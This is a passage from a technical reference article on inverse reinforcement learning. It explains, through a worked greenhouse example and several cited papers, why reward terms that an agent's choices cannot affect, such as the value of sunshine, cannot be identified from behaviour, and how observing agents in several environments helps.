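They then tried two physical simulations. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going round the left side of a wall. For the test, the researchers moved the wall so that the point had to go round the right side. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learnt to run forwards, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each method inferred a reward from demonstrations in the original environment, and the researchers then used that reward to train a new policy in the changed environment.

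The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier approach that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL, which learns a policy without recovering a reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
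| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward may depend on action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy reused unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only version of AIRL did almost as well as training on the true reward. With the ant, it reached only about 41% of the score achieved by training on the true reward, but it was the only method based on demonstrations that got the damaged robot to move forwards. The robot turned round and crawled on its two hind legs. The rewards that could depend on the action mostly rewarded the learner for repeating the demonstrator's movements, which in the maze meant taking a path that was now blocked. The state-only assumption wasn't enough by itself, since GAN-GCL also failed with it. Fu and colleagues say that GAN-GCL learnt poor rewards even for the original tasks.

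The state-only assumption lowered performance when training and test conditions were the same. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. This may be partly because a state-only reward can't penalise effort.

These experiments are good evidence that removing shaping helps a reward transfer, but they couldn't have exposed the problem with sunshine. Neither physical task includes anything like the weather. In the random environments, which have four actions in each of 16 states, a hidden κ would have to satisfy 48 equations with only 16 unknowns. When the transition probabilities are random, constants are almost certainly the only solutions.

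### Later attempts to explain poor transfer

Later results with AIRL were mixed. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that, in the same transfer environments, a learnt reward helped to train new policies without new demonstrations. But *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) lists several studies in which AIRL transferred poorly. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits AIRL's guarantee to deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, and econirl's software documentation, *AIRL*, calls the claim "narrow".

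Zhang and colleagues blame the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside AIRL. Some algorithms save computation by reusing data from the learner's earlier policies, but must reweight those data to match the current policy. This adds noise, which Zhang and colleagues argue makes the inferred reward less accurate. They recommend using only fresh data to infer the reward, and reusing old data afterwards, when a new policy learns from that reward in the changed environment. They report that this significantly improves transfer in mazes and with modified ants.

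That may well be good engineering advice, but they also claim to show that AIRL's framework isn't at fault, and that argument fails. They replace decomposability with a condition on the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, averaged over its actions. The condition holds when constants are the only functions of the state that always equal their own expected value one step later. They say it is necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant.

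The greenhouse meets this condition, although the gardener's reward for sunshine is not identifiable. Cao and colleagues' agent with only one action also meets it. The proof starts with an unknown change in the reward and an equation that links it to a change in the values. It then solves the equation with the change in the reward set to zero, so it assumes that no such change is possible instead of proving it. Averaging over the agent's actions also discards the comparison between actions, which is the observer's only evidence.

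Zhang and colleagues also prove that if transition probabilities are random, their condition holds with high probability when there are many states, even with a few known obstacles. Random transition probabilities would almost certainly satisfy Cao and colleagues' condition too, provided the agent has at least two actions. But these results are of little use for a greenhouse, where the probability of sun tomorrow is exactly the same whether the gardener waters or waits. Probabilities drawn at random for each action would almost never match like this, so assuming random transitions amounts to assuming that the gardener can influence the weather.

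## What learning algorithms output for a term the data leave undetermined

A program that estimates a reward function has to return a number for every part of it, including the parts that behaviour does not reveal. Suppose an observer describes the gardener's reward with three weights: w for each day she waters, m for each day with moist soil, and s for each sunny day. The true values are −1, 3 and 10. With λ at 1, the log-odds that she waters are w + 0.9m = 1.7 in every state, and s does not appear in them. Whatever the program returns for s therefore comes from its design and not from her. (The greenhouse calculations below are original to this reference.)

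### Fitting the probabilities of actions

The most direct method is maximum likelihood. The program starts with some weights, works out how probable they make the recorded actions, and adjusts them step by step to raise that probability. Let p be the probability of watering under the current weights. Each day she watered adds 1 − p to the gradient for w, and each day she waited subtracts p. The gradient for m is 0.9 times the same sum. The gradient for s is exactly zero, because changing s does not change p.

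The program therefore returns the weight on sunshine at its initial value, whether that was 0 or a random number such as 0.37. An observer can detect this by running the program from several starting points and checking which weights differ between runs.

The starting point also affects the other two weights. If both start at zero, they rise in the ratio 10 to 9 until w + 0.9m reaches 1.7, at w ≈ 0.94 and m ≈ 0.85. These weights fit the gardener's behaviour perfectly, but they imply that the gardener enjoys watering.

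Many programs also penalise large weights. Even a tiny penalty drives s to zero from any starting point, because the data do not favour any other value. The observer then gets the same answer on every run, so comparing runs no longer reveals that the data leave s undetermined.

### Matching average features

Maximum causal entropy IRL, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, approaches the problem differently. It looks for the most random policy that collects the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator, such as the same discounted number of watered days. Each weight is a multiplier that enforces one of these matches, and the algorithm updates it by

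new weight = old weight + step size × (recorded average − average under the current policy)

If the current policy waters too rarely, w rises, the policy waters more, and the difference shrinks. But no policy can change the number of sunny days. The expected discounted number starting from a sunny day is 7.1875 for every policy, so the difference for s never changes.

With unlimited data, the difference between the recorded average and the expected 7.1875 is zero. With 100 long recordings, it is typically about 0.14. If the recorded average is 7.30, every update raises s by the same amount, and after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, s has risen by about 11. If the weather had been slightly duller than expected, s would have fallen instead. It never settles, because the updates could remove the difference only by producing a policy that changes the weather, and no policy can do that.

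Gleave and Toyer prove that this update follows the same gradient as maximum likelihood, but the proof requires the frequencies of the recorded transitions to match their true probabilities exactly. They call this a reasonable approximation for large datasets. It is reasonable for w, because a small error in the gradient causes a small error in the estimate, but the gradient for s consists entirely of error.

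If the algorithm subtracts a penalty of 0.05s² from its objective, s stops drifting and settles at 0.1125/0.1 ≈ 1.1. With 100 times as many recordings, the sampling error would typically be a tenth as large, and s would be about 0.1. As the data grow, the estimate approaches zero whether the gardener loves sunshine or hates it.

### When the model lets the agent choose its luck

Those methods return a weight that the data do not support. The original maximum-entropy model can do something worse, which is to produce apparently strong evidence for the wrong weight. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It gives every trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This works when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, the obvious extension is to multiply by the transition probabilities:

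P(trajectory) ∝ (product of its transition probabilities) × exp(total reward)

Gleave and Toyer warn against this formula because it implies that a high reward can make a lucky outcome more likely than chance allows. In their example, an agent can take a long, safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the same reward half the time and otherwise gives −100. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5. Under the trajectory model, though, the agent can secure the good outcome at a "log cost" of log 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that an agent that discounts the future heavily enough will favour the shortcut.

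In the greenhouse, the same formula implies that a gardener who loves the sun will get more sunny days. The table gives the predicted chance that a sunny day follows a sunny day in a two-day recording. It leaves out discounting for simplicity.

| Weight on a sunny day, s | Trajectory model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.02% | 80% |
| −1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 92% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 80% |

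The weather does not depend on her preferences, so a sunny day is followed by another 80% of the time. In the trajectory model, only s = 0 fits that rate. After 10,000 pairs of days that begin with a sunny one, the estimate has a standard error of 0.025, so the observer would report a weight of zero, give or take 0.05, when the true weight is 10.

The observer has only measured the weather and found that the gardener does not control it, which should have been built into the model from the start. This result looks like a discovery that she is indifferent to sunshine because it is the same from every starting point and becomes more precise with more data.

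The causal version avoids the mistake by scoring only the agent's choices, given what it knew when it made them. The transition probabilities still affect the probability of a recording, but they do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The method is called "causal" because it uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment, so an agent that maximised it would seek out actions with unpredictable results.

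The two models agree when transitions are deterministic. If sun and rain strictly alternated, every possible trajectory from a given start would contain the same weather, and s could not be inferred under either model. The problem is therefore easy to miss in tests without randomness. Gleave and Toyer write that guided cost learning, a later method that works on simulated robots, is also well founded only for deterministic environments.

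### Bayesian methods return the prior

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the observer believes about the weights before seeing any data. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded actions under each set of weights. That probability does not depend on s, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the data leave the distribution for s unchanged.

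If the prior links the weights, the estimate of s can change. Suppose the observer assumes that people who love plants also tend to love sunshine, and so gives s and m a joint normal prior with a correlation of 0.5, where each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. If the observer knows that watering reduces her reward by 1, they can infer from her behaviour that m is 3. The mean of s then rises to 1.5, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 4.3. This may be a sensible inference, but it depends entirely on the assumed correlation.

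The Bayesian answer has the advantage of including the uncertainty. An observer who compares the distribution of s before and after can see that the recordings added nothing. A user who receives only the mean cannot see this, and if the prior is symmetric around zero, they will again get zero. Gleave and Toyer add that Bayesian IRL is difficult to scale and that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments.

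Choosing a neutral prior is also difficult. A popular choice gives equal probability to every reward function whose values all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has any data.

### Linear programmes that compare good and poor behaviour

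Another family of methods describes every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, then picks one by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints. The constraints allow a constant reward, under which any behaviour is optimal. To avoid this, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the reward that most favours the expert over a poor policy, such as one that picks actions at random.

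This comparison gives no information about sunshine. An expert gardener and a random one both get sun on two-thirds of days in the long run, so s adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. It also cancels in the constraints, because it adds as much to the best possible return as to the expert's. If s is a separate weight, the solver can return any permitted value for it.

The outcome is stranger if each combination of state and action has its own reward, as in both papers discussed here. Without a limit on the rewards, the programme could then make the gap arbitrarily large, so the 2024 method keeps each reward between −1 and 1 and sets it to zero for combinations that never occur in the data. For an expert who starts with moist soil and waters every day, the solution is a reward of 1 for watering moist soil in any weather, with no separate term for the sun.

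*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The programme then assigns a reward of 1 to the action and conditions whose frequency is highest for the expert relative to the random gardener, measured by the difference in percentage points, and 0 to everything else. The reward goes to watering moist soil on a sunny day, which accounts for 67% of the expert's days and 18% of the random gardener's. Watering moist soil on a rainy day accounts for 33% and 9%.

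The programme puts the entire reward on sunny days only because they are more common, though an observer might conclude that this gardener loves them. In a rainier town, it would put the entire reward on rain. In either town, its output would be the same if the gardener hated the sun.

The 2026 method is designed mainly to combine several imperfect demonstrators, and it does this well. In a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, because each new demonstrator visited places that the others had missed. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. But more demonstrators would not help the method infer a reward term that none of them can affect, such as the value gardeners place on sunshine.

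### Picking one reward from the compatible set

A researcher could report the whole set of compatible rewards, usually called the feasible set, instead of choosing one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this set as everything the expert may be trying to achieve, but also argues that it has limitations and that a more powerful concept is needed. For the gardener, the set contains every possible value of s. Reporting the whole set is honest, but a program that has to act needs a more definite answer.

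Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of choosing into three groups. Best-case methods take any compatible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Worst-case methods seek the policy with the smallest loss under the most unfavourable compatible reward. This requires a limit on the size of rewards and is often hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss over all compatible rewards, given some weighting of them.

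Their own method outputs the average of the compatible rewards. They limit the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards themselves, which makes every policy that the expert might show equally likely. For an entropy-regularised agent that visits every state, their formula for the average gives log π(a|s), up to rescaling. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward function when every state has a value of zero. The two match because each state's value is as likely to be positive as negative, so the values average to zero.

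The gardener's average reward is therefore −0.17 for watering and −1.87 for waiting, regardless of the soil or the weather. For an optimal agent, the formula is even simpler and assigns 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to any other action.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert encounters it. In the greenhouse example, this gives 0.94 for watering plus 0.85 for moist soil, minus a constant. Maximum likelihood reached the same weights when started from zero, because both methods find the smallest pair that fits.

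Both rules assign nothing to sunshine. The table also shows what they predict if the hose works only half the time or not at all.

| Reward function | Watering | Moist soil | Sunny day | Waters, hose works half the time | Waters, dead hose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gardener | −1 | 3 | 10 | 59% | 27% |
| Lazzati and Metelli | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Belomestny and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0 | 79% | 72% |

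Each reward function leads to the right policy in the original greenhouse, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that theirs always does. In other environments, their reward tends to make an agent repeat the expert's actions. They simulated a grid with the direction keys reversed, so that pressing left moved the agent right, and under the new policies the agent still largely pressed the same keys as the expert.

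The researchers are mostly careful about what their choices mean. Lazzati and Metelli say they use their prior as a mathematical tool and do not assume that the expert's reward came from it. Belomestny and colleagues write in their abstract that their framework "resolves this ambiguity", but explain later that it selects one representative from the compatible set. They also prove how quickly their estimate approaches this representative with more data. Even a very precise estimate can therefore be far from the gardener's actual reward.

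*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses sparsity and rank to favor simple rewards. Simplicity is often a good guide when extra terms would improve the fit only slightly. A sunshine term doesn't change the fit at all, so a rule that prefers fewer terms will always leave it out.

### Acting on the default value

A weight of zero does no harm as long as nobody can affect the weather. But the gardener might buy a robot that can draw a blind over the glass. Keeping the blind drawn would save 0.1 a day on water and wouldn't harm the plants, but it would make every sunny day as gloomy for her as a rainy one. She would lose 10 on each sunny day, or about 6.7 a day on average.

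A robot with s = 0 draws the blind, because its reward function counts a saving from doing so and no cost. It would do the same for any s below 0.15. If feature matching had raised s to 11, the robot would leave the blind open, but only because the weather had been unusually good during the recordings.

Knowing that it is uncertain doesn't help the robot much. Lazzati and Metelli prove that minimising the average loss over a weighted set of rewards is the same as maximising the average reward. A robot with a wide, symmetrical prior for s therefore behaves as if s were zero. With the prior about plant lovers, which gave s a mean of 1.5, it would leave the blind open.

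Suppose a robot knows only that s lies between −1 and 1, and wants to minimise its worst-case loss. Leaving the blind open could lose up to 0.77 a day if the gardener dislikes the sun, and drawing it could lose up to 0.57 if she likes it. The robot's best plan is to draw the blind on 57.5% of days, chosen at random. None of these robots has learnt anything about the gardener's feelings. Uncertainty becomes useful only if the robot has another option, such as asking her.

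*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) studies how to prevent this kind of unintended indifference. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room will knock over a vase in its path. People forget to mention the vase because they have always walked around it. But this habit also leaves evidence in the room, because if someone has been living there and the vase is still standing, they have probably been avoiding it.

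The algorithm needs only the state of the room when the robot arrives. It assumes that a person with an entropy-regularised policy has been acting there for some time, accounts for all the ways that person could have produced the present state, and searches for reward weights that make this state likely. Because it uses the causal model, it does not treat a lucky outcome as something the person chose.

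A robot using this method in the greenhouse could learn about the gardener's reward from a single look at the soil. The soil would be moist with probability 85% if her reward is the true one, and 50% if she cares about neither watering nor soil. Moist soil is therefore evidence that she has a reason to water. The robot would learn nothing about her reward from a sunny sky, because the long-run probability of sun is two-thirds whatever she wants.

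Shah and colleagues found the same limit in one of their tests. They placed the vase on the robot's route but far from any path the person would have taken. The person would have left it intact whether or not they cared about it, so the algorithm could not infer that breaking it was bad. An algorithm can infer preferences from the state of the world only where someone's choices could have changed that state. If the greenhouse had always had a blind, and the robot arrived on a sunny morning to find it open, the robot could have learned something about the gardener's preferences regarding sunlight.

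## Watching the same agent in several environments

If behaviour reveals a reward only where the agent's choices can affect it, an observer can try changing what those choices affect. The faulty hose has already shown how this works. The gardener and her double, who loses 2.8 by watering and gains 5 from moist soil, water equally often with a good hose, but on 59% and 37% of days with one that works half the time. Someone who watches them in both greenhouses can tell them apart. (The greenhouse calculations in this section are original to this reference.)

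### An experimenter who chooses the environment

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed this remedy in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and an experimenter who can control where each action leads. They treat the reward's overall level and scale as a choice of units, since no experiment on an optimal agent can reveal them.

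If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a two-stage procedure recovers everything else. The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates, so finding the best of 1,000 states takes about ten experiments, and finding the worst takes about ten more.

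The second stage places the other states on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). In each state, the agent chooses between staying there permanently and a gamble that puts it permanently in the worst state with probability α or the best state with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent, the state's reward is 1 − α. The experimenter finds this value of α by binary search, again for all states at once.

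To the gardener for whom watering is free, a day is worth 13 with moist soil and sun, 10 with dry soil and sun, 3 with moist soil and rain, and 0 with dry soil and rain. The procedure would recover these values as 1, 0.77, 0.23 and 0, which include the value of sunshine. But the experimenter would have to let her choose between endless sun and endless rain.

Amin and Singh agree that such power is unrealistic, so they also consider an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. Their algorithm tracks all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far, then picks the environment guaranteed to shrink this set the most, whatever the agent does.

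One test used mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, where the experimenter could choose the walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. If the agent walks straight to the best square, an observer can't tell whether it also values another square on the way. If a wall makes the best square much further away, the agent may settle for the other square, which shows that the agent values that square too.

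Amin and Singh measured the largest error in the reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With one maze, the lowest error they could get was above 5. After 25 mazes, the algorithm's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The algorithm reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Changing the walls works well here because it changes which squares the agent can easily reach. If the agent's reward also depended on weather it couldn't affect, no arrangement of walls would reveal that part of the reward.

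### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the agent is entropy-regularised and the observer knows the regularisation weight λ. This holds even if the reward depends on the action.

Suppose two candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour in both environments. The difference between them may depend on the action, but in each environment its expected discounted total must be the same under every policy. By the general test for such terms, there must be functions w and w̃ of the state for which

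w(s) − γE[w(s') | s, a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s') | s, a]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. Both sides equal the difference between the two rewards. Constant functions always provide a solution, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both environments. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if every solution has a constant w or a constant w̃. They prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant, unless no single reward fits both sets of behaviour. That second outcome is informative too. It means that the agent's reward changed between the environments, or that the observer has the wrong model of how it chooses.

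In the greenhouse, let c be the gardener's reward for watering and m her reward for moist soil. With λ at 1, the log-odds that she waters are

c + 0.9m = 1.7 with the good hose

c + 0.45m = 0.35 with the faulty one

Subtracting gives 0.45m = 1.35, so m is 3 and c is −1. With one greenhouse, the observer had only the first equation, which her double also satisfies.

The observer can also work out m and c by comparing two gardeners who differ in patience. Suppose a second gardener has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. She waters on 62% of days, so the observer learns that c + 0.5m = 0.5, and again finds that m is 3 and c is −1. This is harder to arrange in practice, because the observer would have to find two people with the same preferences and different discount factors, and know both factors accurately.

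### Checking whether the environments differ enough

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation that a computer can do easily. For each action a, the paper places the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is 2n − 1.

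With the two hoses, the greenhouse matrix has eight columns and needs a rank of 7, but its rank is only 6. The observer can recover the rewards for watering and moist soil but not the difference in reward between a sunny day and a rainy one.

If the environments differ only in the discount factor, the rank condition becomes the same condition under which an observer could recover a state-only reward from a single agent. The example of the cat with the open door therefore satisfies it, and the greenhouse example again does not.

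Rolland and colleagues tested 100 pairs of environments with 18 states, five actions and random transition probabilities. Every pair had the required rank of 35. They also simulated a grid of 100 squares on which a random step sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move. There, they could recover the reward up to a constant by watching one agent with a 40% chance of a random step and another with a 20% chance, or by watching two agents with different discount factors and the same chance of a random step.

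Two environments can pass the test and still give a poor estimate if they differ very little. Suppose the second hose works 99% of the time. The gardener then waters on 84.2% of days with it and 84.6% with the first hose, and the observer has to infer m from that gap. To estimate m with a standard error of 0.1, the observer would need about 19 million days with each hose, compared with about 5,800 days each if the second hose worked half the time. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to small errors. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of their test for cases where the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities.

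### Why more greenhouses do not reveal the value of sunshine

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if some part of the state depends only on its own previous value, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even if that part behaves differently in each environment. The following derivation, worked out for this reference, shows exactly which reward terms cannot be identified.

Let P and P' be the transition probabilities of the weather in two greenhouses, with discount factors γ and γ'. Take any function w of the weather. The reward g = (I − γP)w depends only on the weather and is hidden in the first greenhouse. It is also hidden in the second if some function w' satisfies (I − γ'P')w' = g. Because γ' is below 1, the matrix I − γ'P' always has an inverse, so there is exactly one such function:

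w' = (I − γ'P')⁻¹(I − γP)w

This is the expected discounted total of g in the second greenhouse. The gardener doesn't affect the weather in either greenhouse, so both equations hold whatever she does. If w is not constant, then g is not constant, so w' is not constant either. The pair of greenhouses is therefore never value-distinguishing.

For example, suppose the second greenhouse is in a town where each day is sunny with probability 0.3, whatever the weather was the day before. In the first town, the gardener's total from sunshine is 71.875 starting from a sunny day and 56.25 starting from a rainy one. In the second, the totals are 37 and 27. Both pairs come from the same reward of 10 for each sunny day, and neither affects her watering.

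Every additional greenhouse also has its own matching function. The discount factors don't matter, because the inverse exists for all of them. The argument still works if the weather also affects the soil, because g depends only on the weather.

Two experiments by Rolland and colleagues show this limit. In one, wind pushed the agent around the grid in a random direction at each step. Watching agents under different wind patterns removed some ambiguity, but only up to the fourth agent. The researchers suspect this number is related to the number of possible wind directions.

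The other experiment simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes in ways it can't control. The model had 400 states, so the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had only 552. That leaves 248 dimensions of the reward undetermined, including the constant. Productivity took 20 values, so a reward for productivity alone accounts for only 20 of those dimensions. The two environments differed only in how much productivity fluctuated, which probably explains most of the rest.

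Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, capital and investment, which let them recover the reward exactly. But none of these features depends on productivity alone, so the assumption had already ruled out the hidden term. We could recover the gardener's reward in the same way by assuming that it doesn't include sunshine, even if it does.

For many purposes, the hidden term does no harm. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learnt in two environments leads to the right policy in a third exactly when watching an agent in the third would reveal nothing new. An observer who has seen the gardener with both hoses can correctly predict that, with a dead hose, she will water on 27% of days. The observer can make such predictions for any greenhouse where nobody controls the weather.

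### Choosing environments, or pooling agents

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so researchers have recently studied which environments to use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. Feedback from one yields a reward that works in both, while feedback from the other leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failures in the first.

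*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for choosing environments from a fixed list. The observer first watches the expert in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. The loss from using the learnt reward in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested.

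Their algorithm also keeps the weight on sunshine from drifting, as it can under ordinary feature matching. It identifies which combinations of weights the expert's behaviour can reveal in each environment and ignores the sampling noise in all the others. But if the gardener cannot influence the weather in any environment on the list, the method cannot recover anything about the weight on sunshine. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to environments that are not on the list, but only up to an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. That error would show up in a greenhouse where the gardener can control the sunlight with a blind.

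Another approach keeps the environment fixed and varies the agents. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that many agents' rewards are different mixtures of a few shared components. If one agent never visits some state, the observer can fill the gap with data from agents that do. But adding agents doesn't help recover a reward term that none of them can influence, such as gardeners' preferences about the weather.

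An observer can also choose one of the compatible rewards by convention and transfer that. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy, then study how errors in the estimated reward affect decisions in the new environment. Their method makes those decisions less sensitive to such errors, but it cannot correct a bad convention. If the observer sets the reward for waiting to zero in every state, they will wrongly predict that the gardener will water as often with the faulty hose as with the good one.

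### One chance to change the weather

To reveal what sunshine is worth to her, the gardener needs some influence over the weather, but a little is enough. Suppose that on one rainy day she gets a single chance to make tomorrow sunny for certain. Tomorrow would otherwise be sunny with probability 0.4, so she can raise that probability by 0.6. Starting from a sunny day instead of a rainy one is worth 71.875 − 56.25 = 15.625 to her, because one sunny day makes others more likely. The chance is therefore worth

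0.9 × 0.6 × 15.625 = 8.44

Suppose she can have it only by doing extra chores, each as unpleasant as watering. An optimal gardener would do eight chores but not nine, so the observer could work out that a sunny day is worth between 9.5 and 10.7 more to her than a rainy one. An entropy-regularised gardener with λ = 1 would agree to eight chores 61% of the time. If she disliked sunny days as much as she likes them, she would agree about once in 14 million times.

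This choice works like the first stage of Amin and Singh's procedure, but it changes the weather for only one day. Together with the two hoses, it identifies the gardener's whole reward function up to a constant.

She might accept the offer partly because she enjoys operating the weather machine. To check, the observer can offer the same chance with a machine that works only half the time, just as they compared the two hoses. The log-odds of accepting then fall by 4.22, and any pleasure she takes in using the machine cancels out of that difference.

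She also has to believe that the machine works. If she privately thinks it fails half the time, she will do only four chores for it, and the observer will conclude that she values sunshine about half as much as she does.

People make choices that affect how many sunny days they get. Suppose the gardener has to choose between identical greenhouses in the two towns, and it is raining in both. The greenhouse in the sunnier town is worth 56.25 − 27 = 29.25 more to her, so her choice is evidence about her preferences that years of watching her in either town would not provide. If a state is unreachable, as the cellar is for the cat, we can make it reachable by opening the door. How often the cat then goes into the cellar is evidence of how much it likes being there.

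Sometimes an observer can, in practice, test only a slightly different reward. If the gardener uses a blind or a lamp, the observer can learn how much she enjoys a bright greenhouse. But she may like sunny weather for another reason, such as the good it does her neighbours' crops, and the observer can't learn how much she values that from her use of the blind or lamp.

In other cases, the agent's influence is too small. Someone who cares about an election on another continent could give money to a campaign. If her gift has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, and the result is worth 1,000 to her, that chance adds only 0.001 to the value of giving. Any pleasure she takes in giving would easily hide so small an amount. No experiment can give people influence over the past, and some experiments would be wrong to run, such as putting a child's health at risk to find out how much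 her parents value it.

### When the agent's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that every reward function is then compatible with any observed policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

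A less trivial example is a gardener with all her preferences reversed. She enjoys watering, hates moist soil, and loses 10 on every sunny day. She also uses the softmax in reverse, so she takes an action more often the worse it is for her. The two reversals cancel, so she waters on 85% of days with the good hose and 59% with the faulty one, and 61% of the time she does eight chores to bring on a sunny day.

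The action-independent term cancels in every environment, because the cancellation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a single policy, but they also remark that observing the agent in many tasks may not resolve this kind of ambiguity. An observer can infer how much the gardener values sunshine from her use of the weather machine only by assuming that she tends to choose what she prefers.

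Not knowing λ is a much smaller problem. A gardener with twice the rewards and twice the λ behaves like the original in every environment, so not knowing λ only prevents the observer from learning the scale of the rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse gardener, because a reversed reward with a reversed planner is about as simple as the original pair. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as a planner that ignores rewards. They also prove that if a person's reward could be anything, any policy chosen to serve that person has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst policy. This is because whatever a policy gains under one reward function, it loses under the opposite one.

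The observer therefore has to make an assumption about people's rationality that their behaviour cannot confirm, but it need not be exactly right. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert is not quite optimal for the assumed λ, their guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short.

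## Firms' entry and exit: normalised payoffs in econometrics

Economists infer firms' costs from what firms do, much as an observer infers a gardener's rewards from her watering. A hotel chain may keep its accounts private, but anyone can see when it opens or closes a hotel. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to estimate the payoffs that would explain such decisions.

Kang proves that these models yield the same choice probabilities as IRL with an entropy-regularised agent, so the same reward terms cannot be recovered in either case. Economists call the reward a payoff and a prediction about changed conditions a counterfactual. According to Rawat and Rust, machine-learning researchers mostly want to train agents, while economists mostly want to predict the effects of a new tax or subsidy. Economists have therefore studied closely which counterfactuals can be wrong when the payoff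 is undetermined.

### A firm with three unknown costs

Each year a firm decides whether to operate in a market. If it does, it earns a variable profit of 1.5, which is its revenue minus the costs that depend on how much it sells. An economist can estimate this part from prices and quantities. The other payoffs are harder to see:

- a fixed cost of 1 for every year in which the firm operates;
- an entry cost of 5 if it did not operate the year before;
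- a scrap value of 3, which it receives if it operated the year before and now stops.

A firm that stays out gets nothing. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 1, a firm outside the market enters in 30% of years, and a firm inside stays in 76%. (The firm, its numbers and the calculations that use them are original to this reference.)

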